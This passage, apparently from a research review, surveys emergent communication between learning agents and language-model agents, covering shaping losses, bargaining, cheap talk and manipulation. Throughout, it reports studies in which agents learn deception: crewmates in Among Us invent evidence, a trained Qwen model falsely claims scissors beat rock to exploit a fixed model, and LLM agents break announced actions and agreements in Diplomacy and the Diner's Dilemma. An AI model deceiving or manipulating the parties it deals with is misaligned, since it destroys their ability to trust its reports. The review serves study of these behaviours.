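| Collect, paint or deliver one to three blocks, 3 colours | 5% | 22% | 93% |

The fixed strings show how much a stable code helps, even an arbitrary one. Bogin and colleagues say the later drop occurred because the listener could no longer decipher the random strings. The number of strings to memorise can't be the reason, since the task with collecting and painting has only 18 possible goals, compared with 24 in the eight-colour task. The additional missions are harder to complete by chance, so the listener has fewer successes to learn from. The consistent speaker may have done better because it tends to use similar messages for similar goals, which lets the listener apply what it learned from one goal to others.

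### Messages made of real numbers

The signalling loss of Eccles and colleagues depends on how often the speaker uses each symbol, so it doesn't directly apply to messages made of real numbers. To push such messages apart, Villanger and Bojesen (2024), in *An Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, add a penalty for any two messages in a batch of games that are closer than a set distance. The penalty grows as the messages get closer. Each number in a message lies between −1 and 1, and the two ends count as the same point, as on a circle.

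In one of their games, a guesser has to find a sequence of three letters from a three-letter alphabet. A speaker that knows the sequence sends the guesser a message after each guess. A perfect pair would score 1 on average, and a pair without communication would score at most 0.11. The scores below are averages over the best batch from each of 30 runs.

| Channel | Speaker learns from reward | Signalling loss | Both |
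|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers, with the listener's gradient | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Real numbers, without it | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Symbols, without it | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

Adding the loss to the reward helped in every comparison. The loss alone did best where the speaker could also learn from the listener's gradient. Villanger and Bojesen suggest that the reward mostly added noise there, because a single message can hold the whole sequence and the speaker only has to make different sequences distinguishable. When the messages were symbols and the speaker received no gradient from the listener, the loss alone did worse than the reward alone.

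In their other game, two agents divide items that they value differently. Shaping raised the score from 0.95 to 0.99 when no gradients passed between the agents. But agents can score about 0.92 in this game without communicating. Learning was also unstable, and reporting scores from the best batch partly hides this instability.

### Training messages to describe what the speaker sees

*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* reports a separate test of Eccles and colleagues' losses. In its two tasks, a channel trained by reward alone brought no measurable gain. With the shaping losses, the gain was 0.060 in the image task and 0.552 in the other. The gains were larger, at 0.266 and 0.807, when speakers learned to send messages from which a decoder could reconstruct their observations, though the margins of error overlap in the second task.

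In 2025, *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* developed this idea further. Each agent learns to reconstruct its own observation from everyone's messages, and its message policy learns to make this easier without receiving any task reward. Another term keeps the choice of symbol partly random, much as the target entropy does.

In one test, only one of two agents sees whether the right answer is left or right. Each earns 1 for answering correctly and loses 0.1 otherwise, so the informed agent gains nothing by sharing. Without communication, the pair's combined reward can average at most 1.45. Agents trained with the reconstruction loss came close to the maximum of 2, while agents that learned messages from reward did no better than agents without a channel. When both agents had to be right to earn anything, learning from reward worked, but it was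 slower and the final reward was lower. The informed agent in the first test also had no reason to hide the answer, and the study excludes direct competition.

Liu (2025), in *AI Mother Tongue*, argues that losses for signalling and listening may be over-engineering, because agents with a learned set of symbols can communicate without these losses. But the symbols come from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, so they carry information about the speaker's observations before the agents receive any reward. The signalling loss is meant to have the same effect, so Liu's result is better evidence that another form of shaping works than that agents don't need shaping.

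### Useless talk and gullible listeners

The signalling loss rewards messages about irrelevant facts as much as messages about useful ones. This matters little in the digit task, where the speaker sees hardly anything except its digit, but in Treasure Hunt the finder could satisfy the loss by reporting its own position. The listening loss can also work against the task. A collector that already sees the treasure should go straight to it whatever the message, but the loss still rewards it for reacting to the message. Small weights on the losses reduce both problems, and a designer could also phase the losses out once the agents are using the channel.

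Shaping also makes it harder to test for communication. Agents trained to signal and to react will usually show positive signalling and positive listening, whether or not this helps them. Reward comparisons are still informative, as are interventions that check whether the listener reacts in the right way. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses signalling and listening only as measurements after training. In one of its examples, a blind agent turns towards the prey one step after a teammate broadcasts having found it.

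A more targeted approach rewards messages and reactions that bring listeners closer to the truth. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this with language models playing *Among Us*. Four crewmates carry out tasks while an imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the players talk and then vote to eject a suspect. The training program records each crewmate's suspicions before the discussion and after every message. A listening loss trains crewmates to identify the real imposter. The speaker's reward is the change in the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates assign to the real imposter. If the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.3 after a message, the speaker receives 0.4.

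With both terms, crewmates won about twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of this improvement came from learning to listen, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Reward from the game alone did not preserve listening, and models that could initially identify imposters soon voted for everyone with equal probability.

Crewmates trained with the speaking reward sometimes invented evidence against the real imposter, since a convincing lie that leads others to the right suspect earns as much reward as a true report. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behavior potentially dangerous outside the game. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent, so that only the imposter spoke and they could vote it out. Freezing one crewmate's policy prevented this, because that crewmate didn't learn to stay silent.

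Eccles and colleagues tested only fully cooperative tasks. They acknowledge that both losses could make agents easier to exploit when interests conflict, but suggest this may be less of a problem because the losses mainly help get communication started. Their listening loss rewards a listener even for following a liar. The loss in Among Us instead trains crewmates to find the truth, so they can learn to discount misleading messages. For this, the training program must have access to the truth, and the designer must decide which fact matters.

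It also offers only partial protection. Sarkar and colleagues trained imposters with the speaking reward reversed, who learned to accuse innocent crewmates in the same style as crewmates did. Crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. After several rounds of the two sides training against each other, the crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games.

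## Experiments with agents whose interests conflict

Imposters and crewmates want opposite outcomes, so they have little reason to be honest with each other. In many other situations, such as bargaining, interests conflict only partly. Equilibrium theory allows some informative communication in these cases, but researchers have less often tested whether learning agents develop it. In the simulations that Lazaridou and Baroni describe as representative of the field, all agents share one reward.

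### Bargaining with binding offers and with cheap talk

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained two agents to divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent values each kind of item from 0 to 10 and can't see the other's values. The agents take turns proposing what they will keep, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they don't agree within a limit of four to ten turns, both earn nothing. The limit varies at random because otherwise the first agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

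The agents communicate through two channels. The proposal channel shows each proposal to the other agent, and a proposal binds the agent that made it. The cheap talk channel carries a short string of symbols with no preset meaning. When the proposal channel is closed, proposals still determine the split, so an agent that accepts one does so without seeing it.

Selfish agents, each trained on its own reward, learned to bargain through the proposal channel. In one game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8 points, each cherry at 7 and each strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. A first asked for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, although there was only one strawberry. B made the last offer, which gave B four peppers and one cherry, worth 35 points to it, and left A with items worth 37. Their combined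 72 points fell only 5 short of the best possible total.

The table gives the agents' combined reward as a share of the maximum.

| Training reward | No channel | Cheap talk only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| The sum of both | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Cheap talk did not help the selfish agents. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent took everything, though which agent did so varied from game to game. Agents that shared a reward learned to use cheap talk, but they had little to gain because they already scored 0.95 without communicating.

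Cao and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the agents' private values from their messages. For agents with a shared reward, the classifiers identified 81% of B's values but only 26% of A's, compared with 20% when the messages were blank. B had become the speaker and A the listener, and A used both agents' values to find a good split. For selfish agents, the figures were 25% and 21%, so their messages contained almost no information about their values.

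Cao and colleagues relate this failure to Crawford and Sobel's theory, which they read as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That reading is too strong, since the theory rules out complete honesty but allows coarse messages under moderate conflict. They also suggest that the agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could not later hold an agent to account when its words didn't match its proposal.

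### A game with adjustable conflict

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) varied how much the interests of a speaker and a listener conflict. The speaker sees its own target, a random angle on a circle. The listener's target is *b* degrees further round, so *b* sets the degree of conflict. The listener sees neither target. It receives one symbol from the speaker and chooses an angle. Each agent's loss is the distance between that angle and its own target.

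Suppose *b* is 60° and the speaker's target is 40°, so the listener's target is 100°. If the listener chooses 70°, each agent loses 30. If it chooses 100°, it loses nothing and the speaker loses 60. When *b* is 0°, the agents have the same target, and when it is 180°, whatever one gains the other loses. Without communication, each loses 90 on average.

The speaker learned from reward alone, and the listener from the gradient of its own loss. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested values of *b* from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. For each value, they tried 100 random combinations of learning rates, network sizes, vocabulary sizes and entropy bonuses, averaged each combination's loss over five runs, and reported the combination with the lowest combined loss. This method can show that selfish agents are able to communicate, but not that they usually will.

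With moderate conflict, the agents learned to communicate without needing a shaping loss or influence bonus, and they did better than they would have without messages. Their combined loss rose with the degree of conflict, *b*, and from about 120° the transfer of information became erratic and negligible.

Part of that rise comes from the increase in *b* itself. Even if the listener knew both targets exactly, the combined loss could not fall below *b*, so it would still rise from 0 to 180 across the seven settings. The combined loss therefore overstates how quickly communication declines.

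Noukhovitch and colleagues take the results as confirmation of Crawford and Sobel, but they did not work out the equilibria of their own game, which differ because its states lie on a circle. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the states lie on a line, and each interval of states is 4*b* longer than the one before it. On a circle, the last interval borders the first, so the lengths would have to keep growing and still return to the starting length. This is impossible for any *b* above zero, so even a mild conflict rules out an informative equilibrium as long as the listener has one fixed answer to each symbol, as it does here.

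The agents still communicated, but their codes kept changing. Noukhovitch and colleagues mention in a footnote that their runs generally never settled on one policy, although the losses stayed low. Each agent was probably adapting to the other's latest change. If the listener answers X with 100°, the speaker learns to send X for targets near 100°. The listener then does better to answer X with 100° + *b*, the speaker adapts again, and the code moves around the circle. This resembles the escalator that Calvano and colleagues found with a fully informed listener, but here both agents were learning.

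A rough model of the chase also suggests who gains from it. Let the speaker use X for targets around *s*, and let the listener answer X with *a*. The speaker moves *s* towards *a*, and the listener moves *a* towards *s* + *b*, each at a speed proportional to the distance left. The gap between *a* and *s*, which is the speaker's loss, then settles at

*b* × (listener's learning rate) / (listener's learning rate + speaker's learning rate)

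and the listener loses the rest of *b*. Agents that learn equally fast each lose *b*/2, which is better than silence for every *b* below 180°. If *b* is 120° and the listener learns nine times as fast, the speaker loses 108 and the listener 12, and the speaker would have been better off with no channel.

### Communication and manipulation

Noukhovitch and colleagues found such lopsided results when they replaced the symbols with real numbers. The speaker's network now produced the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the message was a random draw from it. These agents communicated better than those with symbols, as measured by combined loss. But when *b* was 120° or 150°, the listener found its own target almost exactly, and the speaker usually lost close to *b*, well above the 90 it would have lost without communication.

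They call this manipulation. Borrowing from research on animal signals, they reserve *communication* for exchanges that benefit both sides compared with no exchange. In manipulation, one side gains at the other's expense, either because a speaker steers a listener or because a listener reads something that the speaker would be better off hiding. The real-number agents are an example of the second kind. (A predator that finds its prey by the noise it makes is another.)

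Measures of information or influence can't distinguish the two. The messages in these runs reveal the target and the listener responds strongly to them, so positive signalling and positive listening are both present. The combined reward can also mislead, because with *b* at 60°, losses of 0 and 60 have the same total as losses of 30 and 30. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore suggest choosing training settings by the sum of squared losses, which is 3,600 in the first case and 1,800 in the second. They call this a heuristic and recommend comparing each agent's reward with the baseline without communication.

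They also plotted all 100 combinations for each value of *b*, which is better evidence than the best run alone. With real numbers, the speaker's loss tended to exceed the listener's by about *b* at every level of conflict. With symbols, the losses were much closer, though the listener usually did a little better.

In an appendix, the speaker's network learned the logarithm of the variance, which is easier to train than the variance itself, and most of the manipulation disappeared. The agents shared the loss fairly evenly even at 120°, and performance at 120° and 150° was much better overall. Real-number messages therefore do not in themselves favour the listener. Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect that the original speaker had trouble learning, which fits the model of the chase, where the slower learner bears most of the loss. The appendix results also suggest that the limit of about 120°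 in the main experiment comes from the agents with symbols and the way they were trained, not from the game.

### Failing to learn a code and learning to stay silent

Noukhovitch and colleagues then returned to the fruit negotiation. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the experiment with help from the original researchers. With visible proposals, the agents again divided the items almost evenly, but the cheap-talk result did not replicate. In the original, the agents' average rewards were about equal but unstable, because the agents took turns taking everything. In the new version, the first agent took nearly everything, as it did without a channel. Noukhovitch's team could not explain the difference after several weeks of work.

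To test whether the agents were unable to develop a code, Noukhovitch and colleagues gave them a channel that didn't require one. For each kind of item, each agent chose whether to reveal or mask that part of its proposal. An agent can reveal everything by setting three bits, which is far easier to learn than a code of arbitrary symbols. The second agent tended to reveal its proposals, but the first masked everything, and the rewards did not change.

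The first agent learned through training to hide its proposals because it earned less when its partner could see them and hold out for better ones. When a proposal is hidden, the first agent can ask for everything, and its partner may well accept because running out of turns earns nothing.

Silence of this kind looks the same as babbling in the message statistics, but other observations can tell them apart.

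| Observation | If the agents can't find a code | If one agent has learned to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers make the information visible to both | Both agents earn more | The silent agent earns less |
| The agents get an easy, ready-made way to reveal it | Both use it | One leaves it unused |
| The same networks train on a shared reward | They may still fail | They communicate |
| The payoffs change so that both need the information | They may still fail | They communicate |

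The negotiation game matches the right-hand column in every row. The first two rows are more convincing than the others, because a shared reward or new payoffs can also make a code easier to find by making it more useful. It would also help to know how the messages changed during training, since an agent that has learned to withhold information may have sent informative messages earlier, whereas one that never found a code will not have.

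A motive for silence can't fully explain why the symbols stayed meaningless in the original experiment. Only the agent that did better in silence had a reason to hide anything, yet Cao and colleagues' classifiers extracted almost no information from either agent's messages. The other agent probably had no shared code to use, or its partner ignored its messages. The masks also differ from cheap talk in that an agent can use them to withhold its proposal but not to lie about it.

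For the last row of the table, Noukhovitch and colleagues changed the game so that it ended when one agent's proposal matched the other's previous one. An agent could no longer accept a proposal it had not seen. Matching a hidden proposal is hard, so both agents did badly without communication. With cheap talk, both did clearly better, although learning was somewhat unstable and the total reward remained low.

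The selfish agents did learn to talk from reward alone. But the new rule, besides removing the first agent's advantage, turned part of the bargaining into a coordination problem in which both agents lose if they fail to match. The result is therefore good evidence that both sides need something to gain from talking, but weaker evidence that cheap talk can resolve a dispute over who gets what.

### Misleading a partner that knows less

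In the fruit negotiation, an agent could protect its advantage by saying nothing, but in other games a speaker gains by getting the listener to act. *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two agents start with four coins each. An agent either keeps its coins or invests all of them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor that changes from round to round (0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5) and divides the result equally. Each agent gets back half of what its own coins produce, so investing raises its own payoff only when the factor is above 2. At 1.5 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents would earn 6 by investing and 4 by keeping their coins, but each does better by keeping them whatever the other does.

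In one condition, the first agent knows the factor and the second sees only a very noisy reading of it. The first can send the second a symbol before they act. The table shows how often each agent invested after training.

| Factor | Informed agent, no messages | Informed agent, with messages | Uninformed agent, no messages | Uninformed agent, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 17% | 95% |
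| 1.5 | 1% | 17% | 36% | 96% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 89% | 61% | 97% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 90% | 80% | 97% |

When messages were allowed, the uninformed agent invested almost every time, even when this cost it three of its four coins, while the informed agent mostly kept its own coins. Orzan and colleagues conclude that the informed agent learned to deceive its partner. *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), a later journal version of the study, reports the same finding.

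The informed agent clearly benefits, but it is less clear why the uninformed agent keeps believing its messages. The informed agent gains from its partner's investment whatever the factor is, so it has no reason to be honest when the factor is low, and a partner that learned only from reward should come to ignore it. The percentages in the table imply that the uninformed agent's own investments earned it an average of 0.54 coins per round without messages and only 0.02 with them, so it would have done better to rely on its noisy reading.

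The training method may explain the uninformed agent's gullibility. Orzan and colleagues added the signalling and listening losses of Eccles and colleagues to get communication started. The listening loss rewards an agent for acting differently after a real message than after a blank. An agent could satisfy it by investing after every real message and keeping its coins after a blank. Because blanks never occur in actual play, this would produce the nearly constant investment rate of 95–97% in the table. Repeating the experiment without the listening loss would show how much of the gullibility comes from the game. The uninformed agent was harder to exploit when it kept a statistical model of the factors it had seen, investing 47% of the time at the lowest factor and 85% at the highest.

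Orzan and colleagues also cite low speaker consistency as evidence of deception, but this measure can't identify a lie. A speaker that always announced one action and took the other would get the highest possible score, because its messages would predict its actions perfectly. A low score means only that the messages are uninformative about the action. Showing that a message is false requires establishing what listeners take it to mean, for example from how they respond to it, and then checking whether the speaker sends it when that meaning is untrue.

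When both agents had noisy readings, communication raised how often they invested at a factor of 1.5 from 20% to 54%, or from 16% to 65% with the statistical model. Orzan and colleagues present this as evidence that communication helps equally uncertain agents to cooperate, and in the two-agent game it did raise the group's earnings. In a game with three uncertain agents that kept a statistical model, agents without messages invested 1% of the time at the lowest of six factors, where investing destroys coins, and 97% at the highest. With messages, they distinguished much less between factors, investing between 73% and 82% of the time at each one. The group's average gain from investing rose by only about 1%, because losses at the extremes nearly cancelled the gains at middling factors.

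### Announced moves and broken agreements

In the investment game, agents send messages about a fact, the factor. When an agent instead announces an action, the listener must also consider whether the agent will carry it out.

One solution is to make the announcement binding. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes its next action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The agents learn when to commit. If all of them do, the game carries out the proposals, so none can break its commitment. If any agent refuses, all are free to choose any action. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can therefore no longer exploit a cooperative partner by refusing to commit, because a refusal also releases the partner. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and they report that their agents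 earned more than several alternatives, including independent learners.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, let pairs of agents agree on their next moves in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. When agreements were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. When agreements were not binding, an agent that broke them whenever this looked profitable won up to about three times as often as agents that always kept them.

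Kramár and colleagues then gave the other players ways to respond to a broken agreement. Some agents stopped negotiating with the offender for the rest of the game. Others went further and chose moves that both raised their own chance of winning and lowered the offender's. When most agents punished in this way, agents that broke agreements at every opportunity won less often than the punishing agents.

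The last experiment tested an agent that broke an agreement only when the immediate gain was above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate was below another. The researchers tuned both thresholds so that the agent would win as often as possible against six punishing agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its agreements and won just 1.7% more often than its opponents.

The 99.8% figure overstates how trustworthy the agent was. Most agreements concern routine moves, and this agent broke agreements when they mattered most, around turn 82 in games that lasted about 101 turns. Punishment deters an agent only while it still has something to lose. The agent won 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement this way, while a player of average strength would win about 14%.

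These agents did not learn to communicate and act at the same time either. Their action policies came from earlier training without communication and stayed fixed. The researchers designed the negotiation separately and built in the inclination to punish. Learners might gradually give up punishing, because it takes effort that could go into winning, and Kramár and colleagues find that the population is only close to an equilibrium.

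### Repeated play and reputation

The *Diplomacy* results partly support Cao and colleagues' conjecture that repeated encounters would make cheap talk more reliable. The agents met turn after turn and could recognise one that had broken a promise. But repetition is not enough if no agent responds to a broken promise, and in *Diplomacy* the researchers built that response into the agents.

Recognising partners can also make messages unnecessary. Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten, some selfish and some rewarded for the pair's combined score. The community developed a useful language in only one setting, where the agents had no name tags. With name tags, agents could learn which partners were generous and ignore their messages.

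Reputation lets agents threaten strangers with punishment, but it makes credit assignment harder. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which one agent decides how much to give another, and giving lowers its own immediate reward. The recipient then sends a number between 0 and 1 about the donor, which becomes part of the donor's public record. The number is cheap talk, since it affects the recipient's rewards only through how others later behave. Giving raises the donor's later reward only if the recipient reports it, a third agent reads the report and that agent later meets the donor.

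Lin and colleagues put a single learner into a population that already followed fixed rules for judging and rewarding others. Where the task called for a response to the situation, four standard methods that learn from sampled rewards ended up with constant behaviour, such as giving everyone the same amount. The new method fits a model of the other agents' policies to their public behaviour and traces the reward back through that model. It learned what to give and what to report together, and achieved 99% of the reward available under full cooperation. The learner started with no information about which numbers meant approval, but the rest of the population already agreed on this, so the task involved difficult credit assignment but no joint exploration.

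Learners may need either some agents with fixed strategies among them or an extra reward to start cooperating. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Anastassacos and others in which learners with public reputations did not begin to cooperate without one of these.

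## Studies of language-model agents

Language models already share a language, so they don't have to discover a code. If one sends "I'm going left", another can act on it immediately.

Lies are easier to identify when agents already share a language. If agents invent their own symbols, a symbol that accompanies no particular action means nothing. But "I'm going left" keeps its meaning whatever the speaker does next, so it is false if the speaker goes right. A shared language still doesn't give the speaker a reason to tell the truth or make it do what it announced.

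Most studies give a message channel to models whose weights are fixed. They show how communication affects agents that can already talk and act, but not whether agents can learn both together. Only experiments that train both what the models say and what they do can test that, and these are far rarer.

### What conversation adds for fixed models

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two models each have private projects that need different mixes of shared resources, such as wood and stone. They exchange up to five messages each and then submit their claims at the same time. If their combined claims exceed the supply of a resource, both earn nothing. The study kept only scenarios in which every model could find the best joint plan alone when given all the information, so weak arithmetic can't explain the failures.

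Under competition, joint efficiency rose from 18.0% without conversation to 63.2% with it, mostly because pairs claimed more than the supply less often. They stayed within the supply in 21.8% of rounds without conversation and 69.5% with it. These figures imply that, in those rounds, pairs earned about 83% of the best possible total without conversation and 91% with it. The baseline without conversation has only 192 rounds for each level of conflict and covers only pairs of identical models, but the difference is too large to be sampling error.

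The agents often abandoned their agreements. A language model that labelled the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of rounds with excessive claims, though its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers. In some cases, the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new one in its private notes without mentioning its own proposal. In others, it switched to a plan under which it would get more.

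Forgetting explains many of these failures better than deceit does. If an agreement uses up the whole supply, an agent that takes more than its share leaves both with nothing, so the agreement is self-committing. Showing both models all the project details barely lowered the rate of abandoned agreements, from 14.8% to 13.8% in the pairing tested. Still, the study did not separate confusion from deliberate defection, and the agents that switched to a plan that was better for themselves may have been gambling.

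Lorè and colleagues studied whether language models with fixed weights play more steadily when they can exchange messages. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played four repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, in six contexts such as business or teamwork. In one condition, both players sent a one-sentence message before each of the ten rounds. With messages, the average rate at which players switched actions between rounds fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. Play became steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and context, and less steady in five, all of them in social or team settings.

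Qwen and Granite account for most of the average drop in switching. Without messages, both switched more than 90% of the time, usually by alternating between the two actions throughout the game. With messages, their switching rates fell by 83 and 74 percentage points, compared with 15 and 8 for Gemma and Falcon. Lorè and colleagues note that the models may have alternated because they tended to avoid repeating the last letter they had produced. If so, messages helped partly by interrupting this tendency.

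Steadiness is different from honesty, since a model that promised to cooperate in every round and always defected would count as perfectly steady. Messages also raised the share of cooperative choices in the prisoner's dilemma from 59% to 82%. A purely selfish player would ignore promises to cooperate, so these models brought habits from their earlier training that the payoffs alone don't explain.

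### Do fixed models do what they announce?

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared announcements directly with actions. Nine models broke a public promise in 56.6% of one-shot scenarios. However, the researchers had written the promises, and a model may not treat a promise it didn't choose to make as its own. Most of the models usually showed no awareness in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

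A later experiment removed this problem. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models planned privately, announced an action and then acted, over ten rounds. The results depended heavily on the game. In *Weakest Link*, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so players do best by matching one another. GPT-5.2 departed from its announced action in 15.3% of cases in this game, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In the *Diner's Dilemma*, five diners split a bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive meal, although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 departed from its announced action in 96.7% of cases in this game. This pattern is roughly what the theory of self-committing messages predicts.

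Llama 4 Maverick's orders contradicted its announcements almost as often in the Diner's Dilemma, but in the opposite direction. Its copies announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, so they earned more than the GPT-5.2 group. The number of false announcements therefore doesn't show whether any agent was exploited. False announcements can also be uninformative. An agent that always announces one meal and always orders the other has a speaker consistency of zero, because neither its message nor its action varies.

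In the cases where models broke their word most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements were already lies in the private plan. The prompts probably raised this figure, because the models had to state their intended action and intended announcement separately, which suggests that the two could differ, and they saw the plan again before acting.

The models sometimes became more honest without any training, because they could read what had happened in earlier rounds. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played the Diner's Dilemma together, about 90% of their first announcements were false. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal, and they kept ordering it. Each still earned 2.00 per round, the same as when they lied.

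Models can also share a vocabulary but differ in how seriously they take an announcement. A single Llama among four copies of Claude averaged 0.02, while each Claude averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments and the other two models do not. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llamas playing with one another all announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one.

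Agents' announcements and actions also differ in longer games. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared the next move that agents announced in a sustainability game with the move they made. The two differed in 44% of cases when the rules did not permit lying and in 65% when they did, although some agents may have changed plans rather than lied.

In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026), four players could make private, non-binding deals in a game of conquest. The models kept 70.2% of their agreements, about the same share as human players, but their private reasoning showed that they sent deceptive messages in 20.2% of negotiations. Instructing an agent to deceive when necessary raised its win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. Barring an agent from negotiating lowered its win rate to 12.3%, but its opponents could still talk to one another, so this figure measures the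 harm of being left out rather than the benefit of negotiation to all players.

### Training models that can already talk

If deceiving fixed models increases an agent's reward, training on reward might teach the agent to deceive. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using a game called *Trust-and-Split*. Two players each get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Ten coins are each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one free message, and then both claim a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. The game reveals both hands and both claims before the next round.

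If both players claim everything, each gets five coins, and they average 27.5 points. If they tell each other their hands and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins, they average 50. Without communicating, they can hardly do better than 27.5, because neither player can tell from its own hand who has won.

Piche and colleagues trained copies of a model against each other and found that the outcome depended on the reward. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B, each averaged over eight runs.

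| Training | Average reward with copies of itself | Reward against greedy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own reward | 27.5 | – |
| The sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

With a shared reward, the agents learned to communicate and act together almost perfectly. From the start, the models could produce messages describing what they held, so they only had to learn to use that information. This result is the best evidence that pretraining removes the joint exploration problem, at least in a simple game.

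Agents trained on their own reward still reported their hands honestly, but then claimed all the coins. Under the division rule, a larger claim brings more coins whatever the partner holds. The listener therefore has no use for the information, and the speaker neither gains nor loses by being truthful, so training does not push it away from honesty. As in the matrix games of Lowe and colleagues, the messages carry information that the listener does not use, but here the information comes from pretraining instead of shared network layers.

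Agents stopped being honest when they could gain by deceiving their listener. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen against a larger, fixed model, GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to exploit the larger model. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore had the winning hand and should get more of the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A listener that was also learning could have stopped believing such messages. Freezing one agent can help a pair find a shared code, but it also gives a selfish speaker a fixed policy to exploit.

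*Advantage Alignment* is a training method meant to produce cooperation without making agents easy to exploit. It changes the credit for each message or claim to

own advantage + *β* × partner's advantage × sum of own earlier advantages

An advantage is the amount by which a result beats the average for similar games. The sum gives recent rounds more weight, and *β* sets the strength of the extra term. The agents learn to return favours and punish greed, because training encourages choices that help an agent's partner if the agent has recently done well, and choices that hurt the partner if the agent has done badly and the sum is negative.

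The agents also learned to claim nearly all the coins when they had a winning hand and almost none when they had a losing one. They could tell whether their hand was winning only from the messages, so they were both signalling and listening. When Piche and colleagues trained a selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish agent learned to cooperate. But two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and the method needs access to the partner's rewards during training, which a competitor would be unlikely to provide.

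Bargaining experiments give further evidence that reward can teach persuasion and deceit. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on economic results alone. The agent moved from naive bargaining to persuasion and earned more than twice as much as larger general-purpose models. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), trained bargaining agents became deceptive without being rewarded specifically for deception. When one policy learned to play both sides, it settled on an outcome that favoured one side and left the two with less in total than the untrained model achieved.

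### What the Among Us agents learned

The crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained share a goal, so they have less reason to deceive one another. They must also move, complete tasks and vote, and a conversation may affect the result only much later. The training combines the shaping losses for speaking and listening with the game's reward. Leaving aside a further term described below, each learning crewmate's policy changes to reduce

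−*R* + *λ*₁*D* − *λ*₂ ln *p* − *λ*₃Δ*B*

*R* is the reward from the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a small amount for completed tasks. *D* measures how far the model has moved from the original language model. The listening loss uses *p*, the probability that the crewmate assigns to the real imposter. Δ*B* is the speaking reward. The three weights *λ* set the importance of each term.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested the terms of the training objective by leaving some out. Before this training, the model won less than 20% of games, as did a version with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on the game's reward alone clearly improved the win rate, but only to half that of the full method. Adding the listening loss produced most of the remaining gain. The methods ranked in much the same order on other maps and with different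 numbers of tasks and players.

English ability alone was therefore not enough to make these models good at listening. Training on only the listening loss raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in identifying the imposter from 20% to 62%. The game's reward is a poor measure of listening, because a crewmate can lose after voting correctly, or win after voting for the wrong player if the others vote correctly. This credit assignment problem helps explain why training on the game's reward alone did not preserve listening.

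A more encouraging explanation for the speaking reward's small effect is that the crewmates already shared their suspicions in coherent sentences without it, so better listening was enough to make the conversation useful. The untrained model's messages were mostly unfocused, while crewmates trained with the full method often named the imposter and cited evidence, such as a player leaving the room where the body was.

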